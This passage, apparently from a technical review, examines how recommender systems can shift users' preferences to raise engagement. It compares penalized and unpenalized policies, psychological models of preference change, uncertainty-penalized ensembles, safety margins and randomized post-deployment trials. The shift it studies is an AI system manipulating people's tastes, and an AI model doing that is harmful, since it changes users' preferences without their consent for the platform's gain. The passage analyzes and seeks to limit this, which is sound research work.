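Carroll and colleagues also scored policies with fitted user models and compared the results with the oracle scores. Some of these long-horizon policies were trained directly on the simulated users, and others on the fitted user model, as a real platform's would be. The distances below are calculated from their reported engagement scores. The summed score adds engagement under the current, initial and naturally shifted preferences, and higher is better.

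| Policy | Distance from initial preferences: true / estimated | Distance from natural shift: true / estimated | Summed score: true / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on the simulated users | 7.57 / 4.30 | 8.58 / 3.53 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Penalized, trained on the simulated users | −0.93 / −0.15 | 0.71 / 1.54 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the user model | 7.64 / 7.29 | 8.23 / 5.01 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
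| Penalized, trained on the user model | −0.13 / 0.84 | 1.05 / 1.37 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

Most encouragingly, the penalized policy trained on the user model had a true score of 15.52, only 3 percent below that of the penalized policy trained on the simulated users themselves. In this simulation, an imperfect user model was therefore good enough to train a recommender that largely avoided the unwanted shift.

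The estimates also rank each penalized policy above its unpenalized counterpart. A designer who only had to choose between the two would choose correctly.

A designer with a shift budget of, say, 5 for each distance would do less well. The unpenalized policy trained on the simulated users would pass because its estimated distances are 4.30 and 3.53, although its actual distances are 7.57 and 8.58. The unpenalized policy trained on the user model would fail, although its estimated distance from the natural shift is only 5.01. Large errors don't affect a ranking unless they change the order, but a budget requires accurate distances.

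The estimates make the policies look more alike than they are, because they understate the large distances of the unpenalized policies and overstate the small distances of the penalized ones. They also understate how much the penalty reduces engagement. For the policies trained on the simulated users, the penalty lowers estimated engagement by only 3 percent, from 5.58 to 5.42, but it lowers true engagement by 30 percent.

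Carroll and colleagues write that the relative ordering of the policies stays the same, which is true within each pair but not across all four. The penalized policy trained on the simulated users has the best true score, while the penalized policy trained on the user model has the best estimated score. The gap is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if a policy adapts to the quirks of the model it was trained on.

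Training on the user model had a more serious effect on the unpenalized policy. Its true engagement was 6.40, compared with 7.49 for the policy trained on the simulated users, but it shifted preferences about as much. A company relying on an inaccurate user model could shift its users' preferences without getting the full gain in engagement.

A likely reason for the underestimates is a lack of relevant data. A recommender that moves users toward 270 degrees would probably show many slates in a row centred near there. Half of the interactions in the data used slates drawn at random from 36 possible centres. The chance that all ten slates in such an interaction had centres within 60 degrees of 270 is about 1 in 27,000. The 7,500 interactions used for training therefore most likely contained no such run, and the model had to extrapolate from shorter ones.

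The largest errors were in the score under naturally shifted preferences. The estimates from the fitted models were 2.05 for the unpenalized policy trained on the simulated users and 1.48 for the one trained on the user model, but the true scores were −1.09 and −1.83. This score relies on the network that predicts counterfactual preferences, which Carroll and colleagues found in a separate test to be somewhat less accurate than the others. They attribute the lower accuracy to the approximate starting point and to the difference between the random recommender and the recommenders that produced the data.

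### Rival accounts of how preferences change

More data would not be enough if the user model could not represent the way people actually change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn three effects from psychology into rules for a recommender simulation:

- Mere exposure makes people like whatever they see often. After each item x, preferences become u + γ(x − u), where γ is the fraction of the way they move toward the item.
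- Operant conditioning, as they model it, moves preferences toward an item that was better than expected and toward its opposite if the item was worse than expected. The size of the move depends on the size of the surprise. (The printed formula for surprise subtracts the rating from the expected rating, which would reverse the effect that the text describes.)
- Hedonic adaptation returns people to a baseline b. Preferences become u + γ(b − u), whatever the recommender shows.

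These rules can give opposite predictions for the same recommendations. Suppose a recommender shows a user the same item ten times, and the item is 120 degrees from the user's preferences. The table gives the results calculated with a rate of 0.1 in each rule. It also includes the rule that Dean and Morgenstern use, in which people move toward items they like and away from items they dislike.

| Rule | Angle between user and item after ten showings |
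|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 32 degrees |
| Hedonic adaptation, if the user starts at their baseline | 120 degrees |
| Dean and Morgenstern's rule | 146 degrees |

If the designer's model used Dean and Morgenstern's rule but users responded to mere exposure, the model would predict that unwelcome content makes users dislike it more, when it actually makes them like it more. The recommender could then shift users in a direction the designer did not anticipate when setting the penalty.

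In simulations of operant conditioning by Curmei and colleagues, a recommender that always showed the highest-scoring item initially increased the user's interest in it. As the user's expectations caught up, a slightly disappointing experience started a decline that continued until the user lost interest altogether. Later the cycle began again with another kind of item. If real users behaved this way, the measured distance would depend on when in the cycle the designer measured it. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature, so they suggest checking this prediction against platform data.

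The assumed rule can also change which policy looks best. When users' preferences are fixed, the standard softmax policy gives the best possible trade-off between engagement and the diversity of what people consume. Curmei and colleagues compared it with a variant that shows only content in the direction the user's preferences have recently moved. The variant did worse with fixed preferences but better on both measures under mere exposure, because it kept users moving through the range of content. Curmei and colleagues consider such deliberate shifting arguably undesirable, despite the better scores.

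Curmei and colleagues also object that nobody established whether the rule for preference change in Carroll and colleagues' simulation applies to recommenders. The rule comes from an economic theory in which people choose preferences that will be easy to satisfy. The criticism affects the simulated test more than the method, since the user model learns from past choices how preferences change. But the test shows only that a network could learn this one rule.

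### When users tire of what they like

Experiments give some evidence that exposure can either increase or reduce people's interest. In an advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each additional exposure to a product image of a given shape raised the shape's rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. In other experiments, happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These exposures were too short to show what months of similar recommendations would do. Dean and Morgenstern also note evidence that people quickly get bored with highly similar content, which would produce the opposite of the feedback in their model.

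The calculation below illustrates what happens if the designer gets the direction of preference shift wrong. It uses Dean and Morgenstern's rule with a step size of 0.1, but it is not a result from their paper. The recommender shows an equal mix of items at 30 and −30 degrees, which holds preferences at 0 degrees under that rule. The figures follow the average effect of this mix on a user who begins 5 degrees off centre. For users who tire of what they like, the calculation reverses the sign of the step size.

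| Recommendations | Deviation if users move toward what they like | Deviation if users tire of what they like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 degrees | 5.0 degrees |
| 10 | 3.1 degrees | 8.4 degrees |
| 25 | 1.5 degrees | 18.1 degrees |
| 50 | 0.5 degrees | 50.6 degrees |

Each recommendation multiplies the tangent of the deviation by 1.025/1.075, or about 0.953, if users move toward what they like, and by 0.975/0.925, or about 1.054, if they tire of things. The designer would expect the mix to correct small deviations, but for users who tire of things, repeated recommendations would make them ten times larger. Items at ±50 degrees would return these users to the centre, but would fail to hold users who move toward what they like.

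Reversing the sign is a crude way to model boredom, because it also makes people warm to items they dislike. That does not affect the table, since the user still has a positive affinity for both items after 50 recommendations. Average affinity would fall from about 0.86 to 0.82 after 25 recommendations and to 0.55 after 50. A designer who compared predicted with actual engagement would probably notice the error, but only after preferences had shifted.

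### Evidence for calibrating the model

Laboratory results could at least rule out implausible rates of change. Suppose a person's rating of an item starts at 4 out of 7 and would eventually reach 7 through mere exposure. A rise of 0.2 points after one exposure implies a γ of about 0.07. In the advertising experiment, the rise was only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, which implies a γ of about 0.01. After 50 exposures, preferences would move about 97 percent of the way to the item at the higher rate and about 40 percent at the lower one. A penalty weight or budget that suited one of these rates could be quite wrong for the other.

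Curmei and colleagues also cite audits of real platforms. Some found that recommended content was more diverse than what people would otherwise consume, and others did not find the strong polarization that theoretical models predict. These findings are a reason to doubt a user model that predicts extreme tastes within a few dozen recommendations. But recommended content and consumption are only indirect evidence about preferences, and preferences could shift without becoming extreme.

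Randomized experiments that measure attitudes are more directly useful. The study of people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election could help calibrate a reference trajectory with no recommender, but it cannot show how accurately a user model predicts the difference between two recommenders.

To calibrate that difference, a platform could randomly assign users to two recommenders, survey them before and after, and compare each group's change with the user model's forecast. One of the recommenders would need to be similar to the proposed one, since a model that is accurate for familiar recommenders may be wrong about a new one. The platform would also need to convert the survey answers to the model's scale, because an angle between preference vectors has no obvious equivalent on a 7-point questionnaire.

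### Combining models and penalizing uncertainty

Designers can hedge against a wrong model by fitting several. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *DARLR*, describe how recommenders trained on past records already do this. The designer fits several models of how users respond to items, averages their predicted rewards and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

r = r̂ − λP

where r̂ is the average predicted reward, P is the uncertainty and λ is its weight. In one earlier method, each model gives a variance along with its prediction, and P is the largest of these variances. Policy training then avoids items whose predicted rewards are unreliable.

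In most such methods, the predicted rewards and uncertainty penalties stay fixed while the policy trains, but DARLR updates both. One part of DARLR picks reference users who are similar to the current user but different from each other, and another uses their predicted responses to correct the reward estimates. The paper reports better recommendation performance on four benchmark datasets.

These tests concern errors in predicted reward and do not measure preference shift. The part of the model that represents each user also stays constant over time, so the model could capture current preferences very accurately and still be unable to represent a recommender changing them.

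A designer using the approach against preference shift would need models that differ in how preferences change. The way the designer combined their predictions would also matter. In the calculation with the two items, one model predicts a final deviation of 0.5 degrees and the other predicts 51. Their average, about 26, is wrong whichever model is right. With a budget of 10 degrees, a designer who used the larger prediction would reject the mix, which is the safer mistake if the designer does not know which model to trust.

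Differences between models' predictions can reveal a wrong assumption only if the models differ in that assumption. Ten networks trained on the same choices with the same faulty choice model may make nearly the same wrong predictions. Their predictions are more likely to differ for slates that rarely appear in the data, so an uncertainty penalty is best suited to errors caused by too little data. Carroll and colleagues did not test whether such a penalty would have exposed the underestimated shift in their simulation.

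### Safety margins

A designer could also set the budget for estimated shift well below the true limit, but the margin is hard to choose. The largest underestimate among the four policies in the simulation was 5.05, for distance from the natural shift. Subtracting this from a budget of 5 leaves slightly less than zero, so all four policies would fail, including the two penalized ones that easily meet the true budget.

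Dividing the budget works better here because the underestimates occurred for the policies with large shifts. The true distance from the natural shift was at most 2.4 times the estimate, so a budget of about 2.1 for the estimated distance would reject both unpenalized policies and accept both penalized ones. But a real designer does not have the true distances needed to calculate this factor, and it could be larger for another policy or population. The calculation shows only that a suitable margin existed in this simulation.

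### Checks after deployment

A small trial of the new recommender would provide the data that the user model lacks. The platform could give the new recommender to a random group of users and keep a similar group on the old one. Occasionally, it could show both groups the same even mix of content and compare what they pick.

The number of choices needed depends on how predictable people are. Under the choice rule in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, about 300 choices from even mixes would locate a group's average preferences with a standard error of 5 degrees if β is 1, and about 40 would be enough if β is 4. Both figures assume that everyone in the group has the same preferences, so a real group would need more. A large platform could still collect enough choices quickly, but a single user would have to see hundreds of unpersonalized slates. The check would therefore be much better at detecting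 an average shift than at finding the few users who shifted most.

The trial also has to last long enough to detect shifts that appear later. In the calculation for users who tire of what they like, the deviation is 8 degrees after ten recommendations, so a short trial might approve a policy that later moves them 50 degrees. A designer could keep the comparison group for months and stop the rollout if the gap between predicted and measured shift grew.

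*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* corrects the recommender as it runs, without an explicit model of how opinions spread. At regular intervals, neural networks estimate people's opinions from recent click rates. A Kalman filter, which updates an estimate as noisy measurements arrive, then estimates how changing one person's recommendations affects everyone's settled opinions. The recommender uses the result to adjust its next recommendations.

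The system uses only clicks once it is running, but its opinion estimator is first trained on examples that include users' opinions, which a platform would have to get from surveys or a similar source. The system also constantly experiments on users by adding random variation to its recommendations to measure their effects.

The paper's guarantee allows for errors in the estimated opinions, but these errors limit how close the system gets to a good solution. One term in the bound grows with the square of the opinion error multiplied by the square of the weight on polarization, so a larger weight can make the recommender more sensitive to these errors.

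In simulations, the system reduced polarization considerably while keeping engagement high. But the simulations did not test preference shift, because the penalty applied to extreme opinions regardless of their cause. The assumption that opinions settle before each new recommendation would also fail for users whose interest rises and falls, as in the operant conditioning model.
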